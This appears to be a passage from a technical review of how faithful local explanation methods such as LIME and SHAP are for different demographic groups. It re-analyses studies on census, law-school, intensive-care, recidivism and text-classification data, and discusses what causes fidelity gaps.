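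The mean residual is zero in both groups, and the parity gap is 0.20 for both the black box and the surrogates. The surrogates therefore preserve fairness perfectly by this measure, but their typical error is 0.2 in group 1 and zero in group 0. If the lender approves at 0.6, the surrogates get both decisions in group 1 wrong and both in group 0 right, a fidelity gap of 100 percentage points. The approval rates still match because one wrong approval in group 1 offsets one wrong refusal.

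Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogates preserve fairness, either. Suppose they are 0.1 too low for everyone in group 1 and 0.1 too high for everyone in group 0. The absolute errors are now equal, but both groups average 0.50 under the surrogates, so the black box's parity gap of 0.20 disappears.

Balagopalan and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns mean differences, not mean absolute differences, but they use it to argue that fidelity gaps matter more for preserving fairness than overall fidelity does. Their argument holds for gaps in signed error, but not for gaps in accuracy or absolute error. For absolute error, the size of the errors matters more than the gap between groups, because the parity gap can change by at most the sum of the two groups' mean absolute errors. If both errors are small, the surrogates must roughly preserve parity, even if the errors are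 unequal.

The theorem also uses each local surrogate only at its own applicant's input, so a constant surrogate can pass, which is also a weakness of point agreement. Dai and colleagues (2021) suggest that parity could instead be computed over the perturbed inputs around each person. Those inputs have no true outcomes, so criteria that depend on outcomes, such as equal error rates, still couldn't be computed.

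### Whether the gap should be zero

Balagopalan and colleagues call an explanation model fair if its fidelity is equally high for all protected groups. Fidelity must be high as well as equal, because a lender could equalize it by adding noise to the better-served group's explanations until they were as poor as everyone else's. Balagopalan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with data on law students. When they kept only the features that carried no measurable information about race, every model put all the students in the same class, so the fidelity gaps were zero but the explanations were trivial.

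An alternative is to maximise fidelity for the worst-served group. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the goals can conflict when a lender chooses one setting for all applicants, 80% of whom are men.

| Setting | Men | Women | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

Setting A has the best average, and C has no gap. B is best for women, the worse-served group under A. There seems to be little reason to prefer C, since both groups do worse under it than under A or B. Balagopalan and colleagues cite research on prediction models in which pursuing equal performance tended to leave every group worse off. They expect a similar trade-off for explanations and suggest that maximising the worst group's fidelity may be more appropriate.

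That goal would allow a large loss of fidelity for most people in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst-served group, and some groups may have low fidelity under any setting. So it seems sensible to report each group's fidelity alongside whichever summary the lender optimises.

The trade-off is probably less severe for local surrogates than for prediction models. A prediction model uses the same parameters for everyone, but a local surrogate is fitted for one person, so improving the fit for one applicant does not worsen it for another. Conflict arises mainly from shared choices, such as the kernel width or a sampler that draws from the whole population. A lender that could tune these for each applicant would have little reason to make anyone's explanation worse.

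### When equal simplicity costs equal fidelity

A shared limit on the length of explanations can create a gap by itself. Suppose a black box is linear for everyone but uses two features for one group and six for another, all independent and equally important. With a limit of two features, the surrogate reaches an R² of 1 for the first group and 1/3 for the second. With a limit of six, R² is 1 for both, but the second group gets longer explanations.

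Dai and colleagues (2022) do not treat unequal explanation length between groups as a fault in itself, because it may accurately reflect a model that uses more information or has a more complex decision boundary for one group. They warn that forcing equal length in that case could greatly reduce fidelity. Unequal length does mean, however, that explanations for one group take more effort to read.

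Adding a single term to a surrogate can sometimes close the fidelity gap. Dai and colleagues (2021) give the example of a black box that predicts yes for members of one group when a feature $x_1$ exceeds 6, and for members of the other when it exceeds 5. A surrogate that uses only $x_1$ can have only one threshold. With groups of equal size, that threshold would be about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When the group with the threshold of 6 made up only 27% of the population, LIME's boundary was much closer to 5, so most of the error fell on the minority. A surrogate that also included group membership, coded as 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, could reproduce both thresholds exactly with the rule $x_1 + \text{group} > 6$.

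Cresswell describes a similar conflict in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. If the sets include the right answer less often for one group, equalising the rates means giving that group larger sets. People make less accurate decisions with larger sets, so this can widen the difference in how much each group benefits. Longer explanations might have the same effect, and fidelity scores would not measure it.

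### Intersecting groups

Fidelity can be equal between the sexes and between races but differ between combinations of the two. Suppose fidelity is 0.95 for white men and Black women and 0.85 for Black men and white women, with the same number of people in each group. The average is then 0.90 for men, women, Black people and white people, so auditing sex and race separately would find no gap, even though the combinations differ by 0.10. Popoola and Sheppard call for explanations to be faithful across all such subgroups, by analogy with an existing requirement that predictions be accurate across them.

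Balagopalan and colleagues leave out intersecting groups because the samples would be too small. Small samples are a serious problem, especially for the shortfall, which depends on the worst group's result. Suppose there are 20 groups of 25 people, and each person's surrogate has a 90% chance of agreeing with the black box. No group is truly worse served, but the lowest observed agreement rate will be about 78% on average, so an auditor would typically find a shortfall of about 12 points.

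One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a small group's score towards the overall average. Popoola and Sheppard use it in a measure of how stable explanations are across intersecting groups. For a group of $n$ people, the group's own score gets a weight of $n/(n+\lambda)$ and the overall average gets the rest, where the user chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 75$, a group of 25 with an observed fidelity of 0.78 and an overall average of 0.90 would get an adjusted score of 0.87. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also shrinks real gaps, especially for the smallest groups.

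### A condition on explanations themselves

Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 framework starts from a different comparison. Let $E(X)$ be the explanation a person receives, $A$ the protected attribute, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ the features relevant to the task, which exclude $A$ and its proxies. Explanations are fair if, for every value $x$ and all groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b).$$

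In words, people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Popoola and Sheppard add five axioms for a fair explanation system:

- Process consistency: similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- Counterfactual stability: changing only a person's protected attribute leaves the explanation about the same.
- Distributional parity: the explanations given to each group as a whole have similar distributions.
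- Actionability symmetry: turning a refusal into an approval costs each group about the same on average.
- Epistemic accessibility: each group is equally able to understand, contest and act on its explanations.

The framework mainly adds a comparison between people with similar inputs. A fidelity gap compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, even if their inputs are very different. In the earlier logistic regression example, the surrogates had an R² of 0.98 for applicants with a 0.50 probability of approval and 0.69 for those with a 0.98 probability. If one group clustered at 0.50 and the other at 0.98, the fidelity gap would be 0.29, yet any two applicants with the same features would get the same explanation. The framework's condition would hold, so the auditor would know to examine where the groups lie in input space rather than look for different treatment of similar people.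 The last two axioms also cover things that fidelity leaves out, though Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing metric measures epistemic accessibility.

The condition does not measure fidelity, so an explainer that gave everyone the same meaningless bar chart would satisfy it. If a black box treats men and women with identical finances differently, faithful explanations should differ too and would violate the condition, while an explainer that hid the discrimination could satisfy it. The condition therefore makes more sense as a test of the black box's reasoning, using explanations that an auditor has already found to be faithful. Distributional parity also needs care because it compares whole groups. If members of one group carry more debt, their explanations may correctly mention debt more often.

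Some of the framework's empirical support is weaker than it looks. Popoola and Sheppard cite Begley and colleagues as finding that explanations in healthcare were less faithful for minority patients, but Begley and colleagues ran their experiments on census and criminal justice data, and their method divides a model's unfairness among its features.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no explanation method limited to querying a model can certify that the model is fair in their sense. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects an auditor's queries and returns fair decisions for them, but unfair decisions for real applicants. Neighbourhood fidelity is vulnerable to this because many perturbed inputs look nothing like real people. Point agreement is less vulnerable, provided the auditor compares each surrogate with the decision the applicant actually received.

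## What has been measured between demographic groups

Two teams published the first measurements of explanation quality by demographic group in 2022. Balagopalan and colleagues counted how often a surrogate predicted the same class as the black box, and found large gaps between groups in two settings and small ones elsewhere. Dai and colleagues mostly evaluated explanations feature by feature, and found gaps in a little under a fifth of their comparisons. The two papers seem to contradict each other about SHAP. Neither team measured how well a surrogate matches the black box across a neighbourhood.

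### Class agreement on four data sets

Balagopalan and colleagues used data on 48,842 people from the Adult census data set, 20,427 law students, 21,139 intensive-care patients and 6,150 criminal defendants. They trained two black-box models, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, on half of each data set and scored the explanations on a held-out tenth. None of the models received the protected attribute. They ran LIME at its default settings and counted a surrogate as right if its output fell on the same side of 0.5 as the black box's.

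The table gives LIME's gaps in class agreement, in percentage points. For the law students, the gap is the average over all pairs of the five racial groups.

| Data set and prediction | Groups | Gap, logistic regression | Gap, neural network | Shortfall, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | 2 sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Law students: passing the bar | 5 races | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
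| Intensive care: death | 2 sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendants: reoffending | 2 races | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

These numbers are more useful than the paper's headline figures of gaps of up to 7% between groups and up to 21% from the average. The 7% appears to be a difference in AUROC and the 21% a shortfall in class agreement, both for the law students. Neither figure reflects the largest gap in class agreement between two groups, which is 20.6 points on Adult.

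Men probably got the worse explanations on Adult. The shortfall is about a third of the gap, so by the earlier formula the better-served sex made up about a third of the people tested, and about a third of the people in Adult are women. If women had been worse served, the shortfall would have been about 13.8 points. The ratio of shortfall to gap is also about a third for logistic regression (0.8 to 2.4) and for the network retrained on equal numbers of men and women (6.4 to 19.1).

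The paper's appendix names the worst-served group only for global surrogates, which imitate the black box over the whole population. On Adult, that group is the majority in three of four cases. The exception is a decision tree fitted to the neural network, but its accuracy figures (1.1 and 3.4) imply that the majority did worse there too, so the appendix may have ranked the groups by AUROC. Across the three data sets with two groups, the majority was worse served in six of the twelve cases. The majority isn't always the advantaged group, since about 60% of the defendants are Black.

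If men were the worse-served group, a gap of 20.6 points also means that LIME disagreed with the network for at least 20.6% of men, because agreement for women can't exceed 100%. The network predicted a high income for about 20% of people, and its rate for men was 16 points above its rate for women, so the rates were roughly 25% for men and 9% for women. Predicting "low income" for everybody would have disagreed with the network for about 25% of men, at most about five points more than LIME did, and would have produced a gap of 16 points. LIME's gap may therefore come largely from outputs that stay below 0.5 for people whom the network predicted to have a high income, most of whom are men.

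Other scores on the same data fit this interpretation. LIME's AUROC against the network was 95.7%, with a 3.0-point gap between the sexes, so LIME ranked people in nearly the same order as the network but put many of them on the wrong side of 0.5. The average signed errors for men and women differed by 0.8 points. By the parity theorem, LIME's average outputs would have reproduced the network's parity gap to within a point, even though the surrogate predicted a different class from the network for at least a fifth of the men.

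The result for law students depends heavily on how the team trained the black box. About 95% of the students passed the bar, so the team duplicated failing students until the two outcomes were equally common in the training data. Without this step, LIME's gap was 2.9 points instead of 12.2 on the neural network and 4.6 instead of 1.5 on logistic regression, so logistic regression had the larger gap. The test set has only about 2,000 students, so a racial group making up 2% of it would have about 40 members, and a shortfall computed from so few people is likely to be noisy.

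### How much of this is noise

Balagopalan and colleagues report statistically significant gaps on all four data sets, but noise alone would usually pass their test at the 5% level. They ran each experiment five times and used a one-sided signed-rank test of whether the gap exceeds zero. The gap is an absolute difference, so it can't be negative, and whenever all five values are positive, the test gives a p-value of 1/2⁵, or 0.031.

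The standard deviations over the five runs are more informative, though they probably understate the uncertainty. The logistic regression's accuracy on the defendants was 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.0. If each run had drawn a new random test set of about 615 people, the accuracy would have varied by nearly two points from run to run, so the runs probably all used the same test set.

If LIME agreed with the network for 95% of defendants in both racial groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.4 points in a sample of 615 people split 60 to 40. The observed gap of 2.4 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, as is the intensive-care gap of 1.4 points among about 2,100 patients. The gap on Adult is far too large to be chance in a test set of nearly 5,000 people.

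For comparison, the team fitted two global surrogates: a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a small decision tree. On Adult, with the neural network as the black box, their gaps were 2.4 and 3.4 points, against 20.6 for LIME. But the team fitted the global surrogates to the network's yes-or-no decisions, which is what the score measures, and fitted LIME to its probabilities, so this result doesn't show that global surrogates are fairer in general. On the law students, the global surrogates' gaps were larger, at 7.3 and 7.4 points.

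The choice of score matters for global surrogates too. When the tree was trained to imitate logistic regression on the intensive-care data, the fidelity gap between the sexes was 1.2 points in accuracy and 8.1 in AUROC. The logistic regression predicted death for about 4% of patients, or roughly 85 people in the test set, so the AUROC for each sex depends on how the tree ranked a few dozen of those people.

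### Feature tests on three data sets

Dai and colleagues compared men with women in German credit applications and student records, and racial groups in the recidivism data. The black-box models were a logistic regression and a neural network with layers of 50, 100 and 200 units. They tested six explanation methods. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE build a local approximation of the model, while vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs.

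Dai and colleagues scored each method on prediction gap fidelity, stability for similar inputs, consistency over repeated runs, and the number of features with a non-negligible weight. For logistic regression, they could also score the overlap with the model's true top features. Of the resulting 162 comparisons between groups, they report 30 (18.5%) as significant.

Each comparison used five random splits of the data into training and test sets, which gave five average scores per group. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the ranks of these ten averages. There are 252 ways to divide ten averages into two sets of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, which occurs when every average for one group is higher than every average for the other. The next possible values without ties are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056. A 5% cutoff would suggest about eight false positives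 in 162 tests, but with these p-values the expected number is closer to five. Both numbers are well below the thirty significant results found.

No single result is convincing, though. Correcting for 162 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0003, which five trials can't produce. The tests also overlap. For the prediction gap on logistic regression, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad have the same p-value on every data set, presumably because they pick the same five features. Since all five splits reuse the same people, a low p-value shows that a gap persists when the data are reshuffled, not that it would appear in a new sample of people.

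| Method | Significant on logistic regression (of 15) | Significant on neural network (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3 | 0 |
| MAPLE | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 |
| Vanilla gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 |

Chance alone would give each method about one significant result. LIME has three. One is a difference in fidelity, measured by prediction gap on the German credit data (p = 0.032). The other two are differences in consistency between runs and in the number of features.

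Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the black box is complex and nonlinear. Across all measures, 15 tests were significant on each black box, which is 21% of the tests on neural networks and 17% of those on logistic regression. The results for prediction gap fidelity alone support their conclusion better, with 7 of 18 tests significant on neural networks and 4 of 18 on logistic regression. But none of the seven significant results on neural networks involved LIME, and only one involved MAPLE.

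The experiment by Dai and colleagues leaves open whether LIME treats groups equally on neural networks. Its p-values for the prediction gap were 0.056 for the students and 0.095 for the defendants, both close to the cutoff. The gaps were also wider on neural networks and varied more between trials, so five trials may have been too few for those gaps to reach significance.

### Why SHAP has no gap in one study and many in the other

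The SHAP results conflict most on the recidivism data, which both teams split by race. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of exactly zero between the groups with both black boxes. Dai and colleagues found a significant difference in prediction gap fidelity with both (p = 0.008 and 0.016).

Both results can be right. Balagopalan and colleagues measured point agreement, which is perfect for SHAP when all the features are included, because its contributions and base value add up to the prediction. Perfect agreement doesn't show that the contributions are meaningful, since a method that randomly divided the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features would also score 100% for every group.

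Dai and colleagues' prediction gap test keeps the five highest-ranked features fixed and measures how much the prediction changes when the rest are perturbed, regardless of what the contributions add up to. Suppose the base value is 0.30 and two applicants each get a prediction of 0.80. For the first, five features contribute 0.10 each and the other five contribute nothing. For the second, all ten contribute 0.05. Adding either set of contributions to the base value gives 0.80, so point agreement is perfect. Perturbing the five lowest-ranked features will probably change the prediction little for the first applicant and more for the second. If applicants like the first mostly belong to one group and applicants like the second to the other, SHAP will show a gap between the groups on this test but none on point agreement.

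SHAP's explanation for the second applicant isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the measured disparity may come from the fixed limit of five, as with any shared limit on the length of explanations.

A similar problem affects the comparison with the true weights of logistic regression. If the features are independent, SHAP's contribution for feature $i$, measured in log-odds, is

$$w_i\,(x_i - \bar x_i),$$

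where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ is the person's value and $\bar x_i$ is the average value. An applicant with an average income gets a contribution of zero for income, however large its weight. SHAP's top features will therefore differ from the model's largest weights even when SHAP is exactly right, and will differ more for some people than for others.

Integrated gradients also multiply a weight by a distance from a reference value. On the German credit data, only these two methods had significant gaps on this test, both with a p-value of 0.008. Vanilla gradients had a p-value of 1.0 on all three data sets, as expected, because the gradient of a logistic regression ranks the features in the order of their weights for everybody.

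SHAP's zeros are also a reason to be cautious about LIME's numbers in the same study. The 20.6 points on Adult measure point agreement too, not how well the surrogates described the network's behaviour for similar people. Dai and colleagues perturb inputs around each person but never compare the surrogate's predictions with the black box's on those inputs.

### Gender gaps in text classifiers

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to text. They used five language models as classifiers, from TinyBERT with 14 million parameters to RoBERTa-large with 355 million, all very small by current standards. The tasks were to identify the gender in a sentence, detect gender stereotypes, and predict reoffending from a defendant's record written out as text. Two of the six explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, are surrogates, and the other four use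 gradients.

Four of the seven measures concern faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is defined here as the fall in the predicted probability after deleting an explanation's top-ranked words, and sufficiency as the fall after keeping only those words. The other two are "soft" versions of these, which mask part of each word's numerical representation in proportion to the word's importance. The remaining three measures assess how concentrated an explanation is and how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

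Scores for male and female inputs differed by a statistically significant amount in 72.4% of 5,040 runs. In 54.8% of all runs, the difference was significant and also had a Cohen's d of at least 0.2. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical standard deviation within a gender. At 0.2, a random input from the better-served gender would score higher than a random input from the other about 56% of the time, if the scores are roughly normal.

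The 72.4% isn't comparable with the 18.5% in Dai and colleagues' study, which ranked ten averages, whereas Dhaini and colleagues ranked hundreds of individual scores. With about 320 test sentences per gender on the gender task, an effect size of about 0.16 is enough for statistical significance, so the 54.8% is the more meaningful figure. That share was 59% for SHAP, 57% for LIME and between 49% and 60% for the gradient methods, so the surrogates did about as badly as the worst gradient method.

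The gender task accounts for 58% of these runs. Its sentences come in pairs that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". The classifier's task is to predict gender, so every comparison between genders is also a comparison between predicted classes. Suppose a classifier is almost certain of the correct gender for both sentences in a pair, but gives "male" a probability of 0.7 and "female" 0.3 once the gendered words are deleted and the sentences are identical. A perfect explanation, which names exactly the gendered words, would then have a comprehensiveness of about 0.3 for the male sentence and 0.7 for the female one. The scores would be equal only if the classifier gave each gender a probability of 0.5 after the deletion.

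Dhaini and colleagues retrained two of the models from scratch on these balanced pairs and still found significant gaps in more than 80% of runs. They take this as a sign that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity. That doesn't follow because, as the example shows, balanced training data do not force a classifier to be undecided when the gendered words are missing. They also observe that the faithfulness gaps for a given model often had the same direction across explanation methods, which suggests that much of the disparity comes from the model.

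The recidivism task is closer to ordinary use because sex only weakly influences the answer. The table gives the comprehensiveness results for the two surrogate methods. A positive effect size means explanations for men scored higher. The averages cover only the significant runs, so they overstate the typical gap.

| Model | LIME: significant runs (of 5) | LIME: average effect size | SHAP: significant runs (of 5) | SHAP: average effect size |
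|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 5 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | −0.48 | 4 | −0.44 |
| BERT | 5 | −0.43 | 5 | −0.42 |
| FairBERTa | 1 | −0.37 | 1 | −0.37 |

For GPT-2 and BERT, explanations were more faithful for women by this measure. An effect size of −0.48 means that a random woman's explanation would outscore a random man's about 63% of the time. For TinyBERT, SHAP explanations were more faithful for men, while the effect for LIME varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.44) that its average is not very informative. FairBERTa, which Meta fine-tuned on text with neutral words in place of gendered ones, had a significant gap in only one run per method. On the stereotype task, however, its comprehensiveness gaps were significant in all five runs for both LIME and SHAP.

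The table leaves out RoBERTa-large because it put every defendant in the same class. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce disparities, partly because RoBERTa had fewer significant gaps on this task, but a model that doesn't distinguish between defendants is poor evidence for that.

The counts for the stereotype task also call for caution. For TinyBERT and FairBERTa, nearly all the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.00 over five runs, so the runs were probably almost identical. One of LIME's results for TinyBERT is counted as significant five times even though its average effect size is −0.01.

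### Later work on other kinds of data

When Dhaini and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they counted three earlier studies of disparities in explanations of this kind, all on tabular data. These were the two 2022 papers and *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, which is mainly about the causes of disparities. Dhaini and colleagues' own results support the 2022 papers' basic finding, that average quality can hide differences between groups, and extend it to text. As in the Adult and recidivism data, the group with worse explanations was not reliably the smaller or the disadvantaged one.

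The idea that nonlinear black boxes produce larger gaps has less support. In Balagopalan and colleagues' main results, LIME's gap in class agreement was larger for the neural network than for the linear black box on all four data sets. But the difference was tiny for intensive care, and it reversed for the law students when the team did not duplicate failing students. Dai and colleagues found no significant gap for LIME on a neural network. Dhaini and colleagues had no linear black box to compare with.

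Evidence from medicine is limited, since the healthcare finding that Popoola and Sheppard cite comes from a paper without healthcare data. Balagopalan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from intensive care, where they found gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 points between the sexes. They did not compare racial groups among the patients.

Popoola and Sheppard describe 2023 work on GradCAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. For men, the highlighted areas were less focused and matched the truly distinguishing features less well. GradCAM doesn't fit a surrogate, so this is evidence of group differences in other explanation methods, but only indirect evidence about LIME.

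Some recent papers on explanation fairness measure something other than fidelity. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the reasons language models write for their own decisions. One of its measures prompts a model to justify the opposite decision in the same case, then computes how much this text differs from the original justification. The paper treats it as a warning sign if the size of this difference varies between groups. This doesn't measure fidelity, because two texts can differ greatly without either describing how the model reached its decision.

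Plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches human judgment, is also separate from fidelity. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured how well the words highlighted by SHAP and integrated gradients matched those marked by human annotators in 20,148 social media posts, many of them hateful. The groups are the people the posts target, such as women or refugees, rather than people who receive a decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest difference between groups under SHAP was 0.07 for BERT and 0.02 for a model trained both to hide group identity and to match the annotators. Under integrated gradients, the reported differences were 0.08 and 0.03. The 0.08 for BERT may be too low, since its scores of 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees differ by 0.11.

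## Why one group gets less faithful explanations than another

Popoola and Sheppard suggest that some groups get worse explanations because of bias in the black box or assumptions built into the explanation method. The difference could also come from where each group's members fall in the input space. Linear surrogates fit badly where the black box is curved, so a group with more of its members in those regions will get worse explanations on average, even if the lender treats every applicant the same way.

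### Splitting a gap in two

Divide the input space into regions that don't overlap. Let $p_a(k)$ be the share of group $a$ that lies in region $k$, and $s_a(k)$ the average fidelity of that group's explanations there. The group's average fidelity is then

$$F_a = \sum_k p_a(k)\,s_a(k),$$

and the fidelity gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$F_a - F_b = \underbrace{\sum_k \big(p_a(k)-p_b(k)\big)\,\bar s(k)}_{\text{location}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar p(k)\,\big(s_a(k)-s_b(k)\big)}_{\text{within regions}},$$

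where $\bar s(k)$ and $\bar p(k)$ are the averages of the two groups' values. Economists use the same arithmetic to split wage gaps into a part due to workers' characteristics and a part due to unequal pay for the same characteristics.

Suppose fidelity is 0.98 in a flat region and 0.80 in a curved one. Group A has 90% of its members in the flat region and 10% in the curved one, while group B is split 50/50. A's average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962, and B's is 0.89. The 7.2-point gap is due entirely to where their members fall in the input space, since members of A and B in the same region get equally faithful explanations.

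Now suppose fidelity in the curved region is 0.80 for A but 0.76 for B. The gap grows to 9.2 points, of which 8.0 are due to location and 1.2 to the difference within the curved region.

In many real systems, the within-region part of the gap disappears once the regions are small enough, because neither the black box nor the explainer receives the protected attribute. Two applicants with the same features therefore get the same prediction and, apart from LIME's random sampling, the same surrogate and fidelity score, whatever their groups. A difference within a larger region only means that the two groups are distributed differently inside it.

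Balagopalan and colleagues kept the protected attribute out of every model, so apart from chance, all the gaps they measured must come from differences in the groups' other features. One example is LIME's 20.6-point gap between men and women on the Adult census data.

Even when a gap arises from where a group lies in input space, the explainer can be the cause. LIME draws its perturbed inputs from the population as a whole, so a small group with unusual features may have few perturbed inputs nearby. A different sampler could give that group much better explanations.

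If the black box receives the protected attribute, the within-region part can be real. A man and a woman with identical finances are then different inputs, and the model may be nearly linear for one sex and sharply curved for the other.

The same problem comes up when auditors compare a model's accuracy between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently for groups with different inputs. They recommend weighting people in the evaluation to control for this. In the example above, giving B's members a weight of 1.8 in the flat region and 0.2 in the curved one matches B's distribution across the two regions to A's. B's average rises to 0.962 and the gap disappears. Weighting works only if both groups have members in every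 region that matters.

Weighting removes the whole accuracy gap only if outcomes depend on the features in the same way for both groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) therefore includes a separate term for differences in outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same features. Fidelity compares the surrogate with the black box, not with real outcomes, so the fidelity gap requires no such term when the black box doesn't take the protected attribute as an input.

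### Four causes in simulated data

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated 20,000 people and introduced possible causes of a fidelity gap one at a time. Each person has a protected attribute A (1 for the advantaged group, 0 for the disadvantaged group), two features, C and L, and a yes-or-no outcome. In the basic version, C has the same distribution in both groups, while L averages 0.7 higher in the advantaged group. The chance of a positive outcome jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 where a weighted sum of C and L crosses a threshold.

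They varied four things:

- **Sample size:** the disadvantaged group made up between 5% and 50% of the training data.
- **Covariate shift:** they removed disadvantaged people with low values of L from the training data, so that it covered between 20% and 100% of the range found in the test data.
- **Concept shift:** they changed how L affects the outcome for disadvantaged people.
- **Omitted variable:** they hid C from the black box and varied how strongly it affects the outcome.

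The black boxes were a logistic regression and a neural network with layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, each trained with and without A. LIME used 1,000 perturbed inputs per explanation and no bins. The fidelity score was again point agreement, meaning class agreement at the explained input. The table shows the gaps in this score, in percentage points, with each cause at its strongest.

| Cause | Logistic regression with A | Logistic regression without A | Neural network with A | Neural network without A |
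|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Covariate shift | 2.2 | 0.05 | 4.46 | 0.84 |
| Concept shift | 0.55 | 0.04 | 5.92 | 27.63 |

Removing C from the neural network's inputs widened the gap from 0.09 to 1.55 points. For logistic regression, the gap was below 0.1 with or without C.

The smallest gaps are probably noise. The test set had about 3,000 people per group, and if LIME agreed with the black box for 99% of each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points.

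In the sample-size and covariate-shift experiments, the outcome depends only on C and L, so A adds no information about it. A black box that receives A can still learn a spurious pattern. In the covariate-shift experiment, people with a low L usually have positive outcomes. Removing disadvantaged people with a low L from the training data makes membership in the disadvantaged group appear to predict a negative outcome. A network that doesn't receive A can still learn from advantaged people that a low L usually goes with a positive outcome, which is probably why its gap was only 0.84 points.

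### Why withholding the protected attribute can backfire

Under concept shift, withholding A from the neural network had the opposite effect and raised the gap from 5.92 to 27.63 points. The simulation's formulas suggest why. At the strongest setting, a person's chance of a positive outcome is 0.9 if the following score is at least zero, and 0.1 otherwise:

$$\text{advantaged: } 0.5C + 0.5L - 0.2 \qquad \text{disadvantaged: } 0.5C - 1.5L - 0.2$$

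A higher L therefore helps advantaged people and hurts disadvantaged ones. (At the setting that Mhasawade and colleagues call "low" concept shift, the two formulas are identical, so there is no shift at all.)

A network that receives A can learn the two rules separately, and each has a straight boundary. Without A, the network receives only C and L, but these nearly determine the group. Among people with the same C, L averages 0.7 higher in the advantaged group, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 within each group if the paper's notation follows the usual programming convention. The network can therefore infer most people's group and apply the right rule to each, but its output has to bend sharply between the two clusters because the effect of L changes sign there. LIME's perturbed inputs cover both clusters, and a single linear surrogate can't represent both the positive and the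 negative effect of L.

If the network does receive A, so does the surrogate. The surrogate can then raise or lower its output for a whole group with a single term, and perturbed inputs with a different value of A count as further away. It still has only one slope for L, which probably explains the remaining gap of 5.92 points. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest more generally that leaving A out may mask its importance in the black box's predictions.

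The network doesn't receive A, so by the earlier argument the entire 27.63-point gap is due to where the two groups lie in input space. Two people with the same C and L would get equally faithful explanations, whichever group they belonged to. Concept shift produced the gap indirectly, by leading the network to learn a function that curves between the two groups' locations.

Logistic regression had almost no fidelity gap under concept shift because LIME can easily reproduce its single straight boundary. But that boundary can't fit two opposite rules, so the difference in the regression's accuracy between the groups grew as concept shift increased.

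In these simulations, withholding the protected attribute helps when the outcome doesn't depend on it once the other features are known, and can do great harm when it does. A lender may have to withhold it either way, because the law often forbids using it as an input.

### The same tests on census data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on Adult. They treat men as the disadvantaged group because men's incomes are harder to predict: the neural network was right for about 91% of women and 78% of men. The gaps between the sexes, in percentage points, were:

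| Black box's inputs | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| With sex | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Without sex | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| With nationality | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Without nationality | 1.3 | 7.0 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives smaller numbers for the same results, such as 2.2 instead of 6.7, because it reports the worst-group shortfall as the gap. The shortfall is about a third of the gap in every row, as in Balagopalan and colleagues' results on Adult, so men again appear to have received the less faithful explanations.

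Several results differ from the simulation. Omitting sex slightly narrowed the gap for the neural network, even though Mhasawade and colleagues had detected concept shift between the sexes in how working hours relate to income. Omitting nationality also narrowed the gap, whereas hiding C in the simulation had widened it.

Sample size mattered in a different way too. In the simulation, the share of disadvantaged people in the training data made no difference to black boxes without A. On Adult, raising men's share from 5% to 50% cut the shortfall from 3.8 to 1.4 points for the logistic regression without sex, and by 0.9 points for the neural network without sex. (The text again calls these numbers gaps, but they match the plotted shortfalls.)

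To create covariate shift on Adult, the team removed men with long working hours from the training data. For the neural network with sex as an input, the shortfall was only 0.5 points when the training and test data overlapped least, and 2.9 points when they overlapped completely. The simulation had shown the opposite pattern, with more overlap reducing the gap. One possible reason is that a network trained only on men who work very few hours will predict a low income for nearly every man. LIME can easily match a nearly constant output, so the gap would be small because the network predicted poorly.

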